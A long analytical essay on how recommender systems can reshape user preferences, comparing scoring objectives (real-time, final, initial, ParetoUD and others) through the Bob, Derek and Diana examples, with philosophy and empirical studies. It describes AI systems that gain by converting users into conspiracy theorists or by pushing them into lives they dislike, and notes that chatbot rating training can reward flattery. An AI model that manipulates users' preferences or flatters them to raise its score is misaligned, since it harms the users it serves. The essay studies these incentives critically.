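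In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive side (system 1) and a considered side (system 2). An item is worth v̄ on average to system 2 while she still wants to be there, and whatever else she could be doing is worth W. After each item, system 2 wants another with probability q. With probability p, the item hooks system 1, and she goes on to the next one whether or not system 2 has had enough. They call p the content's "moreishness".

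Her session therefore has two parts. She first watches 1/(1 − q) items on average that she wants to watch, gaining v̄ − W from each. She then watches another p/(1 − p) items on average because she can't stop, losing W on each. Adding the parts gives

considered welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the welfare would be negative, system 2 foresees this and she doesn't open the app. With v̄ = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8, for example, making the content more moreish has these effects:

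| Moreishness p | Items per session | Considered welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Her engagement is highest when the app is worth nothing to her. Just past that point she quits, after being among the heaviest users. A company that tracked only session lengths would have seen steady progress until she left.

The company could have achieved the same increase in session length, from 5 items to 6, by making content that held her real interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to about 0.83. Her welfare would then have risen to 3.6 instead of falling to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it infers their preferences from their behavior.

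Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping content may also be better. If v̄ in the example rises by 0.8 × p, her welfare peaks at 4 when p is 0.5, compared with 3 for content that isn't moreish at all. But sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.87, when she watches between 11 and 12 items and has lost all the benefit.

The model assumes that system 2's preferences should count over a user's impulses, which someone who trusts her impulses could dispute. It also treats the user's tastes as fixed, but Kleinberg and colleagues note that in addiction, past consumption changes what a person will want later. If months of recommendations made the same videos harder for her to stop watching, that preference shift would raise engagement, but system 2 would not endorse it.

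### Habits that people pay to restrain

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured habit formation and self-control problems. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, they offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use, for three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less also made people want them less. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

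To measure self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits that in most cases they couldn't immediately override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, which suggests they didn't fully endorse their unrestricted use.

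Allcott and colleagues fit an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the effect of the limits, because each day's overuse also strengthens the habit behind the next day's. Participants predicted the lasting effect of the bonus quite accurately but hardly acted on it. When they learned that the payments were coming, they cut their use beforehand by only 12% of the amount the model predicts for people who take full account of habit. This is a problem for the defence of real-time scoring that drew on Stigler and Becker, who assume that consumers consider how today's listening will affect their future tastes.

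In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) say that habit formation alone needn't make people worse off, because it may reflect learning or a beneficial investment, as with a jazz habit. The harm comes when a habit compounds use that people wanted to avoid. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, but also cite estimates that single platforms provide benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion.

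The experiment can't show how much of the habit came from recommendations, because web browsers don't have feeds and people also return to social media for their friends. The participants chose to take part, the surveys guided them through setting limits, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020.

### Ways to put endorsement into the objective

A recommender can't use endorsement unless someone collects it. The simplest method is to ask people about items as they watch and train the system to predict their answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. A small panel under some videos lets viewers say whether they are satisfied, not satisfied or uncertain.

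The company gets answers for fewer than one view in 10,000, because the panel appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of those panels get a click. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing these answers, Li and colleagues train a separate part of the model on the answers. They then add a term to the main objective to favour ranking videos with satisfied viewers above videos with dissatisfied ones.

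In the company's own seven-day test, on 5.1% of its traffic, satisfied survey answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the service and 0.5% in another, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. So a company can use survey answers without losing engagement, at least for a week.

But the survey question is about the video, so a converted Bob would tap "Satisfied" under every conspiracy theory. In effect, the survey measures real-time preferences better. Li and colleagues also checked the answers by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual and dissatisfied ones less, which is some reassurance that people weren't tapping at random. For guilty pleasures, though, the answers to a useful survey would sometimes conflict with engagement.

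Delayed ratings could come closer to measuring endorsement. A service might wait a month, then ask a user whether she is glad about what she has been watching or an interest she has picked up. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender that researchers run with continuing users. Its developers note that surveys can cover long-term effects, such as whether a system helps people develop their interests. They also report that their unpaid volunteers engage very little with the weekly surveys, and they are looking into whether they need to offer incentives. Delayed ratings can also miss the people who most regret using a service, since they may have left before it asks them.

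Users can also say in advance what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested a version of this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked timeline and the ten latest from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones among them 0.18 standard deviations lower.

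Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by these answers. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but mostly because re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, and people were apparently willing to endorse it. Breaking ties against hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without making the timeline more one-sided, but that rule reflected the researchers' judgement rather than the users'. With only twenty tweets to choose from, the researchers also couldn't test whether readers would have welcomed politer tweets from the other side.

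User controls, such as time limits or a button that hides a topic, let people act on their meta-preferences without waiting for a survey. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (2026), the education researcher Emily Weinstein describes a 17-year-old whose feed was full of posts about school proms. The girl doubted that the posts changed how she felt about prom, but she badly wanted to see something else. Weinstein argues that people need more control over their feeds.

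Some users try to steer their recommendations through their ordinary behaviour. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, an interview study from 2025, calls this intentional implicit feedback. A user might skip a video she would quite like to watch because she doesn't want to be shown fifty more like it. A system that treats the skip as a sign of boredom will show her fewer such videos, as she wants, but its estimate of her taste will be wrong.

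### When the change produces the approval

The man who needs his morning argument still wishes he didn't, but after another year of the same feed he might decide that arguing keeps him sharp and that the app helped him. If his later approval makes the shift a good one, the system has improved the shift by pushing him further.

This is the main objection to relying on endorsement, and Bob's ratings show how bad the result can be. Over two steps, real-time scoring gave 0 for converting Bob and 20 for leaving him alone. Suppose the objective also adds 50 points for a shift that the user endorses and subtracts 50 for one that he rejects. The converted Bob endorses his conversion, so if the company asks him after the shift, converting him scores 50 and the system does it. The endorsement term has made conversion the higher-scoring choice after fewer steps.

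If the company uses the original Bob's answer, it subtracts the 50 points instead. Over three steps, converting him still scores higher, 50 to 30. Even with a penalty of 1,000 points, converting him would score higher once the horizon reached 14 steps, because the extra 90 points per step eventually exceed any one-time penalty. A user's refusal would therefore have to rule out the conversion rather than just lower its score.

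One reply to the objection is to ask for consent before the change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could do this if it can predict how a recommendation would affect someone's preferences, much as film classifications warn people what they are about to see. But consent to single recommendations would mean little, because one video has a tiny effect, and the woman who halved her music and documentaries approved of every step. It would make more sense to ask a user whether she would like to get into jazz over the next few months, or to exercise more, which Diana could agree to on a day when she wasn't tired.

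Asking beforehand works less well when people can't imagine the result. A disco fan in 1978 couldn't easily have known whether she would be glad to love hip-hop, so her refusal would have been weak evidence that the change was bad for her. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could change someone's meta-preferences first and then get their sincere approval. They don't know how easy this would be.

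Asking a user about her preferences can influence her answer. Ashton and Franklin propose showing a user what the system believes she likes, such as musicals from the 1970s, and letting her correct it. But their slides for another paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (2022), cite an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg in which researchers secretly altered people's recorded opinions. Many participants then changed their views to match the false record. Telling a user that she loves musicals might likewise encourage her to love them.

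Another reply is to ask users after a break, when habit influences them less. The digital addiction experiment did something fairly close to this, though for a different purpose. After some weeks of reduced use, both treated groups reported fewer signs of addiction and a better match between their actual and ideal screen time. The group that received payments also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on overall well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. These answers are about time spent on a phone, so they are only indirect evidence of whether people would reject a particular taste.

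A break also helps only if the shift wears off. Bob returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone, so after a few weeks the company would hear from the original Bob. If the change were permanent, as in Theorem 1, the company would hear from the converted Bob no matter how long it waited.

The company can instead ask about the process, which I think is too easily confused with asking about the result. 

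Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because people can't understand why they hold the preferences it gives them. In the Harvard Gazette article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, for example by exploiting their ignorance or short-term focus. He also says he likes recommendation algorithms and is grateful when one finds him a book on behavioural economics.

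The converted Bob might also approve of the process if the company describes it as having shown him the truth. But the company could instead ask, without naming the belief the process led to, whether he would accept a system that picks posts to turn him into someone who clicks more. Both versions of Bob might well refuse. The company would then have an answer that doesn't depend on which Bob it asks, without requiring every version of him to approve of every outcome. However, people also pick up many tastes they are happy with through influences they never noticed, so a strict rule against unnoticed influence would exclude many harmless influences.

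### Limits on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, combine endorsement with other safeguards. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. In their proposal, a system should try to improve a person's estimated well-being over time, using only policies that satisfy certain constraints. They call these constraints meta-preferences, although designers would set them and users might not share them.

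The first of five principles, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers of a user's preferences, such as when a job taken to support a family leaves no time for the family. Reflective endorsement limits how much the user later regrets the whole course of events. Bounded influence limits how far the system moves the user's preferences. Epistemic integrity forbids making the user's factual errors worse, and empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping the user's options open when the system's estimate of what they want is uncertain.

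Reflective endorsement is open to the main objection, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences the person has at the end. Bounded influence offers some protection, since a system that can't move her far has less scope to manufacture her approval. Let θ_t be her preferences at time t, π the system's policy and π₀ a reference policy. The gap between them is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

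where E is the expected value under each policy and d is some measure of distance. The policy is acceptable only if

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

where B is a total budget for influence. Unlike a penalty, these limits can't be outweighed by more engagement.

Kanwal and Tran present δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the user is from the reference, not how far she has moved since the previous step, so she could reach the limit in a single step. The budget also counts the same shift again at every step. If a new love of jazz puts her 0.1 from the reference each week, a budget of 2 runs out after 20 weeks, so the formula allows only a temporary interest in jazz.

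Comparing expected preferences can also hide large shifts. Suppose a user would stay at 0 on a political scale from −1 to 1 under the reference policy. If a system is equally likely to move her to −0.8 or 0.8, her expected position is still 0, so the gap is zero and the system passes. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would detect the shift.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave open how to separate the layers, how to measure conflict or regret, which distance to use, how large the limits should be and how to estimate errors of belief. They don't fix the reference policy either, but suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also acknowledge that a reference of no intervention fails when someone's existing preferences involve harm, such as addiction. If the man who argues before breakfast brought that habit from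 another app, helping him lose it would count against the system's budget for influence.

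## Whose preferences should score the outcome

A limit on influence that starts from a man's existing habits treats those habits as the standard, even if he picked up his morning arguments from another app. Other objectives also take some version of the user as the standard. An engagement score uses the preferences she has at each moment. The shift penalty adds the preferences she started with and those she would have formed under random recommendations. A company that wants her endorsement has to ask her either before or after her preferences change. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues formalize this choice mathematically and compare the possible answers on the same few examples.

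### One process with several scorers

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the chance of each next situation after each action, and a reward for each step. A *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process adds a set Θ of possible versions of the user's preferences. Each version θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the value of taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The transition rule also gives the chance of the user's next preferences, so an action can change the user's preferences as well as the situation.

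Any version can score any step, including steps the user goes through with quite different preferences. If version θ scores every step, the expected total for policy π over H steps is

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy gives the highest total for every version of the user that some policy could bring about. Suppose the system exposes Bob to conspiracy theories in k of the H steps. The original Bob rates this at 10H − 110k, and the converted Bob rates it at 200k − 100H. The original Bob's total is highest when k = 0 and the converted Bob's when k = H, so no policy is best for both.

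Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a scoring rule, an ordinary decision process with a single reward can represent the problem, provided the system remembers the whole history and receives the reward calculated by that rule at the end. Standard methods can therefore optimize for any such rule, but they don't help choose one.

Some scoring rules favor influencing a user even when every version of her prefers that the system do nothing. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing is worth 5 per step to the original user and 25 to the changed user, while influencing her is worth 0 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 by real-time scoring. Influencing her in every step but the last earns 185, because it changes her into the version that rates both actions 20 points higher.

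A defender of real-time scoring could reply that the user is better off after her preferences change. That may be true if both versions of her rate outcomes on the same scale, but then it is odd that neither version wants the system to act. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect her autonomy here, and that her ratings should already reflect any such comparison between the two versions.

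### Eight objectives compared

The paper compares eight objectives. It proposes two of them, constrained real-time scoring and ParetoUD, and the other six resemble objectives in earlier work. Unless the table shows otherwise, the system adds up the scores of all the steps and Bob starts in his original state.

| Objective | Whose preferences score the steps | Best policy for Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
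| Real-time | The user's at each step | Convert him if there are at least three steps | Rewards moving people to preferences that score higher |
| Final | The user's at the end | Convert him, even if there is only one step | Ignores any objections the user had before the change |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Leave him alone, but keep exposing him if he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Can lock in the starting preferences, and can still push the user away from them |
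| Natural-shift | Those the user would have had at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving the user's preferences beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each step, but only policies that leave the course of those preferences unchanged are allowed | Leave him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | The user's now, counting only the next step | Leave him alone, but keep exposing him if he is already converted | Misses delayed harm, and makes the system less capable |
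| Privileged | One version that the designers choose | Depends on which Bob they choose | Requires someone to decide which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Often allows only inaction |

One defence of real-time scoring is that if Bob minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would rate the first exposure much lower than −100. Over 30 steps, a rating below −2,600 would be enough to stop the system. But if the original Bob can adjust his ratings to get the result he wants, so can the converted Bob, who could raise his from 100 to 200 a step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two Bobs could keep adjusting their ratings to outweigh each other forever.

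Final scoring has some appeal because people are often better judges of an experience afterwards. But it gives the system even more freedom to influence users' preferences than real-time scoring does. With a single step, leaving Bob alone scores 10 and exposing him scores 100, because the outcome is scored by the preferences he has after the exposure. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward flattery.

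Initial scoring has the opposite problem. A therapy chatbot that kept using a client's first set of preferences would keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed when he signed up, even if he would later have come to question them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the related concern that a model trained on a single snapshot of someone's moral preferences may not fit her later decisions. Collecting preferences again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

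The system may also actively prevent change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first only enjoys delivering finished dishes, but comes to like whatever she does. If she puts an onion in a pot, she'll start to enjoy that too, and so deliver fewer dishes. A robot that scores the game by her initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block her from the pot, even when the onion would help them win.

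Natural-shift scoring takes into account preference changes that would have happened anyway. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system scored this way exposes him to conspiracy content once more and then stops, because he would have recovered by the second step if left alone. Carroll and colleagues consider this rule the closest match to their own 2022 penalty and to the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues.

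Even without population-based training, a recommender that picks videos one at a time can be less myopic than it looks. In 2016 YouTube chose each video for its predicted effect on the watch time of the whole session, which depends on what the system recommends next. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, the system converges on the best long-horizon policy. Their proof assumes accurate predictions, and they also note that real users change and that platforms filter and re-rank their slates.

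Schools and public health agencies already do something like privileged scoring, though it sounds the most paternalistic of the options. Kanwal and Tran describe a tradition, going back to Aristotle, of trying to teach people to want better things, and note that doctors don't treat wishes formed under coercion or illness as fully a patient's own. For a recommender, the obvious preferences to privilege are those the user would have if she were calm, impartial and fully informed. Nobody can put her in that state to find out what she would want, so the designers would have to guess.

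### The poet who dislikes poetry

Scoring by fixed preferences can still give a system a reason to influence the user, even though nothing the system does can change the preferences used for scoring. In an example from the 2024 paper, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then find that he dislikes the life.

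In the paper, the unhappy poet rates each step of life as a poet at −10. Suppose that the ambitious Derek rates each of those steps at 10 and that both versions of him rate any other step at 0. Persuading him takes one step. If the assistant stops encouraging him, he returns to his old life and ambition by the next step.

If the assistant encourages him at each of the 11 steps, he spends ten of them as a poet. Under initial scoring, this totals 100 and leaving him alone totals 0, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. His own ratings at the time total −100. Natural-shift scoring gives the same result as initial scoring, because he would have kept his ambition if the assistant had never spoken to him.

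Under final scoring, the assistant encourages him for ten steps and stops at the eleventh, when his ambition returns. Because the preferences he ends with determine the score for his whole life, the total is again 100, although he disliked every step.

Real-time scoring leads the system to convert Bob but leave Derek alone. Initial scoring protects Bob if he starts in his original state, but it leads the system to push Derek into poetry. Choosing between these objectives by considering only one of the two men would therefore give the wrong result for the other.

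One could object that Derek said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and the assistant took him at his word. Many people think a difficult life of writing is worth having. Carroll and colleagues call the result undesirable but say that readers may disagree with such judgements. The example still shows that scoring outcomes by a fixed set of preferences doesn't stop a system from changing the user.

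Derek's unhappiness is only a side effect, since the assistant gains from his poetry and not from his change of heart. The paper has another, less plausible example in which the system gains from the change itself. Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for, so he aims for two and drinks one. If the system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he drinks two. That scores a perfect 0 by his original aim, up from −1, but −5 by his new, anxious standard. A path-specific score would remove this incentive by calculating how much Charlie drinks as if his aim were still two, but it wouldn't necessarily help Derek.

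### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that doesn't require anyone to choose between versions. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable version θ

This means that the system may influence someone only if no version of her would rather it had done nothing. ParetoUD then picks, from the policies that pass, one that the system can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. (Pareto efficiency is the economists' name for this second condition.)

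The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The system can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would rather cook and the future teacher would rather teach, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the rule permits both kinds of persuasion. However, it doesn't rank them, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide Taylor's career.

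The rule compares each version's ratings only with that same version's other ratings, so it needs no common scale. It also guarantees that no version of the user would have preferred the system not to exist, which none of the other seven objectives can guarantee in general.

But a single dissenting version of the user can block a policy. The original Bob rates inaction at 10H and loses 110 points for each exposure, so he vetoes every exposure. The tired Diana has the same ratings, so she vetoes every nudge to exercise. A disco fan who values disco tracks at 0.6 and hip-hop tracks at 0.2 would veto replacing any disco track with a hip-hop track, and so would never learn to like hip-hop. In all three cases, inaction is the only policy left.

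The problem gets worse as systems become better at changing people. If a music service could teach a jazz lover to hate jazz, a version of her who hates jazz is reachable and can veto any extra jazz, even though nobody intends to create her. Limiting the veto to versions that would exist without the system would prevent this absurd result, but the tired Diana could still veto the nudge.

"Inaction" is also hard to define for a recommender, because it has to show something. In the paper's clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A company that treated its existing engagement-ranked feed as inaction would get a much more convenient standard.

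Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no policy except inaction passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That may be good advice for a recommender that can turn people into conspiracy theorists, but a music service that followed it would give up a great deal to satisfy listeners who will probably never exist.

### The same numbers with another story

Carroll and colleagues use the identical ratings of Bob and Diana to argue that no general objective can be right in every case. Suppose the right policy is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. If a system starts at random in one of the two stories, any general rule it uses will be wrong in one of them.

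A designer who knew the stories could easily write a separate rule for each. A social media company can't do this for every hobby, holiday destination and political party that its feed might make more attractive, so it needs a rule that works on cases nobody has examined.

The natural reply is that the model leaves out meta-preferences, such as Diana's possible annoyance with herself for not wanting to exercise. Carroll and colleagues partly agree. They say their framework expresses preferences about influence only indirectly, and that letting people rate changes in their own preferences would be a useful extension. But they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice.

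So the argument shows that these ratings are insufficient, but it doesn't rule out that other information would be enough. Even with better information, someone would have to decide that Diana's annoyance with herself should outweigh her wish to stay on the couch.

Better ratings would also depend on how the company words its questions. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people are more willing to choose a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the chances are identical. Similarly, Bob might rate the same content differently if the company called it "alternative news" rather than "conspiracy theories".

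### Parfit on desires that have gone

The poet example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but in the original nobody persuades the narrator to write and no unhappy poet appears. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit's narrator wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later lost interest. He did lose interest, without ever deciding that poetry mattered less. Parfit asks whether the old desire gives him any reason to write poems now, and thinks most people would find it hard to believe that it does.

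Parfit argues against the theory that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself over a whole life. The theory has awkward results if what is best is the fulfilment of all one's desires, with equal weight for each period. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, then losing all interest in the city with a few years left to live. His fifty years of strong desire could outweigh everything he will want from now on, so under this theory it would be irrational for him to stop donating.

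One possible answer is that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like swimming then. Parfit thinks many of the desires we expect to bring us satisfaction are of this kind. That would include most tastes in entertainment. A listener who wanted disco in January probably didn't want the service to keep playing it after she stopped enjoying it, so her January tastes are little reason to play it in June. The original Bob's wish is different because he doesn't want conspiracy theories even if he comes to like them.

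Parfit prefers to judge what someone has reason to do by what she wants or values at the time of acting. His case is clearest for values. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that it would be irrational to require him to give equal weight to values he now thinks worthless. If the young man expected to become wiser, he would already have begun to accept the later values. The original Bob could say the same to anyone who told him to consider how much he'll enjoy conspiracy theories once he believes them.

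This view is closest to initial scoring with constant replanning. At each step, the system scores the whole future by the user's current preferences, and if those change, it replans using the new ones. It would never convert Bob, but it would follow any change in his preferences that came from elsewhere, as would a system using a path-specific score that freezes preferences at each decision. Real-time scoring doesn't match this view because it lets future versions of Bob score their own steps, which gives the system a reason to create them.

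Carroll and colleagues examine this kind of replanning in an appendix, and Derek's case shows how it can go wrong. The system pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious and lets him leave once he is unhappy. If his ambition then returns, the system pushes him into poetry again, and this cycle could repeat for the rest of his life.

What a person has reason to do can also differ from what someone else should do for her. Parfit says that when we judge what would be best for another person, we should weigh all parts of her life equally, even if respect for her autonomy stops us from overriding her present wishes. A recommender acts for other people, so Parfit's arguments about rational choice don't apply to it directly.

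Philosophers also disagree about whether past desires count. Luper doubts Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about in *Past Desires and the Dead*. The talk *Past Desires and Well-being* reports that some theorists think fulfilling an unconditional past desire makes someone's life better now, and argues that they have to give up that view. If Luper's doubts are right, the case for scoring by initial preferences is stronger, at least for preferences the user meant to last.

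### Pettigrew on a vote among selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Richard Pettigrew proposes that decisions take into account the values of a person's past, present and future selves. His example is his own long decision about whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that someone in this position should think of himself as a group of selves with different values and choose for the group, using a weighted average of what they want.

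In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) first considers several rival solutions and finds none of them convincing. One is that a person's basic values never really change, which is close to Stigler and Becker's view of tastes. Another is to rely on higher-order values, which resembles judging changes by meta-preferences. Another is to look for a single true set of values, as privileged scoring does.

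His own view supports something like the shift penalty, which is also a weighted vote among versions of the user. But recommenders can create voters on purpose, which an adoptive parent can't easily do. Suppose each of Bob's ten steps contains one self, and each self rates his whole life. If the system leaves Bob alone, all ten selves rate it 100. If the system exposes him at every step, the first self rates it −1,000 and the nine converted selves rate it 1,000 each, for an average of 800, so with equal weights the system should convert him.

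To prevent this, the original self needs at least 45% of the vote, the same weight the penalty needed, although he is there for only one step in ten. Someone deciding whether to adopt can choose such weights for himself, perhaps giving more to the selves he feels closest to, but a company would choose them for millions of people. Its vote would also share the penalty's problems with Diana and with the need for a common scale.

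Pettigrew applies his view to nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. One test of a nudge is whether the person being nudged judges it legitimate. Pettigrew takes up a worry raised by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Final scoring has the same weakness. He proposes judging the nudge by the aggregated preferences of the person's selves instead, which is an improvement if the weight given to each self doesn't depend on the nudge. Otherwise the nudger can win approval by producing more selves who approve.

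### Paul on experiences nobody can judge in advance

Both approaches assume that the user can say how much she would value each outcome. In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul argues that people can't do this for some experiences. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) explains that having a first child may be both. If it is both, someone choosing whether to have a child doesn't know what it will be like or what she will want afterward.

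Bykvist describes the second difficulty, normative ambiguity, as a question of which self to consult, the career-minded person who is choosing or the family-minded parent she expects to become. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows the ratings each version of a person would give and how each action changes those ratings. The versions still conflict under this assumption, and they take this as a sign that better prediction won't resolve the conflict.

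Paul's argument weakens the case for initial scoring of anything unfamiliar, such as hip-hop in 1978. But it doesn't strengthen the case for final scoring, because the user's later rating comes from tastes that the experience gave her. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul says that one *can* decide rationally to have a child. She rejects making that decision by imagining what it would be like and assigning values to the results.

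She suggests reframing the choice as whether you want to discover what the experience is like and who you will become. None of the eight objectives includes this question. The nearest equivalent is asking for consent before a change, if the service asks users whether they want to explore a new genre rather than how much they expect to enjoy it.

Few recommendations are likely to be transformative in Paul's sense. A hip-hop track takes three minutes and commits the listener to nothing, so it is easy to find out what it is like. Months of conspiracy theories could well change someone's core preferences, but no single video does, and the feed never presents Bob with a decision like having a child. A platform also has more evidence than a prospective parent, because it can look at thousands of earlier users who went through the same change. It could tell a new user how many of them were glad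 they had changed, though she would still have to decide how far to trust people whom the change had made more alike.

Rushton adds that avoiding new experiences also changes people. Someone who decides in her early twenties never to risk them will be a different person in middle age as a result. This counts against the objectives that treat inaction as the safe choice. A service that plays a disco fan only disco for thirty years has affected who she becomes, but constrained real-time scoring and ParetoUD will both allow this if playing disco counts as inaction.

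## How much recommenders change preferences in practice

All of these objectives assume that recommenders can change their users' preferences. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist after one exposure because the researchers who invented the example specified that he would. If real recommenders barely change anyone's tastes, most of the objectives will lead to nearly the same recommendations, and a company that adds a shift penalty will lose clicks to prevent something that rarely happens. The simulations and feedback-loop models can't show how much real recommenders change preferences, because their designers built the shifts into them.

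### What would count as proof

If a music service adds jazz to some listeners' playlists for three months and they end up playing twice as much jazz as everyone else, they may have come to like jazz. But the service may also have picked people who already liked it, or the listeners may just play whatever is at the top of the screen.

Random assignment deals with the first alternative. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that alternative can matter. The researchers used the viewing records of two million American Netflix users to estimate why people who are recommended a title watch it more often than an average user who isn't. About 51% of the gap was there because those people were more inclined to watch the title anyway. Another 7% was the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone, and the remaining 42% was there because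 recommendations had more effect on the people Netflix chose to show them to. An analyst who attributed the whole gap to the recommender would overestimate its influence by a factor of about two.

To address the other alternative, researchers need to measure something other than what the listener consumes on the same feed. They could look at what she types into the search box, what she plays on another service, or how she rates a fixed set of tracks that everyone in the study hears.

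The difference should also persist after the treatment ends. Once both groups are getting the same recommendations again, any remaining difference must come from what happened earlier. But returning both groups to the ordinary recommender may not give them the same recommendations, because it uses their listening histories. After three months of jazz, the listener's history is full of jazz, so the system will keep offering her more of it than it offers other people. Her listening could stay different for a year even if her tastes hadn't changed. A clean test has to show both groups the same slates afterwards, or delete the treatment period from the histories that the recommender uses.

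Requiring a change to persist is also too strict a test for some purposes, because a real shift in preferences may fade once the feed stops reinforcing it. Bob is a sincere conspiracy theorist while he uses the feed, but he recovers without it, so researchers who waited a month after he stopped would find nothing unusual about him.

### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

The oldest experiments test how predicted ratings, such as a film site's estimate that a user will give a film four stars, affect the ratings users give. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate films they had rated before. When the site showed no prediction, the new ratings were quite consistent with the earlier ones. When it showed a false prediction one point above or below a person's original rating, the new ratings tended to shift toward the prediction.

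Those users were remembering films they had already seen. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested people who were watching something for the first time. In one experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a made-up prediction of their own rating, either 1.5 or 4.5. The average ratings were:

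| When and how viewers saw the prediction | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as being in early testing | 2.83 | 3.08 |

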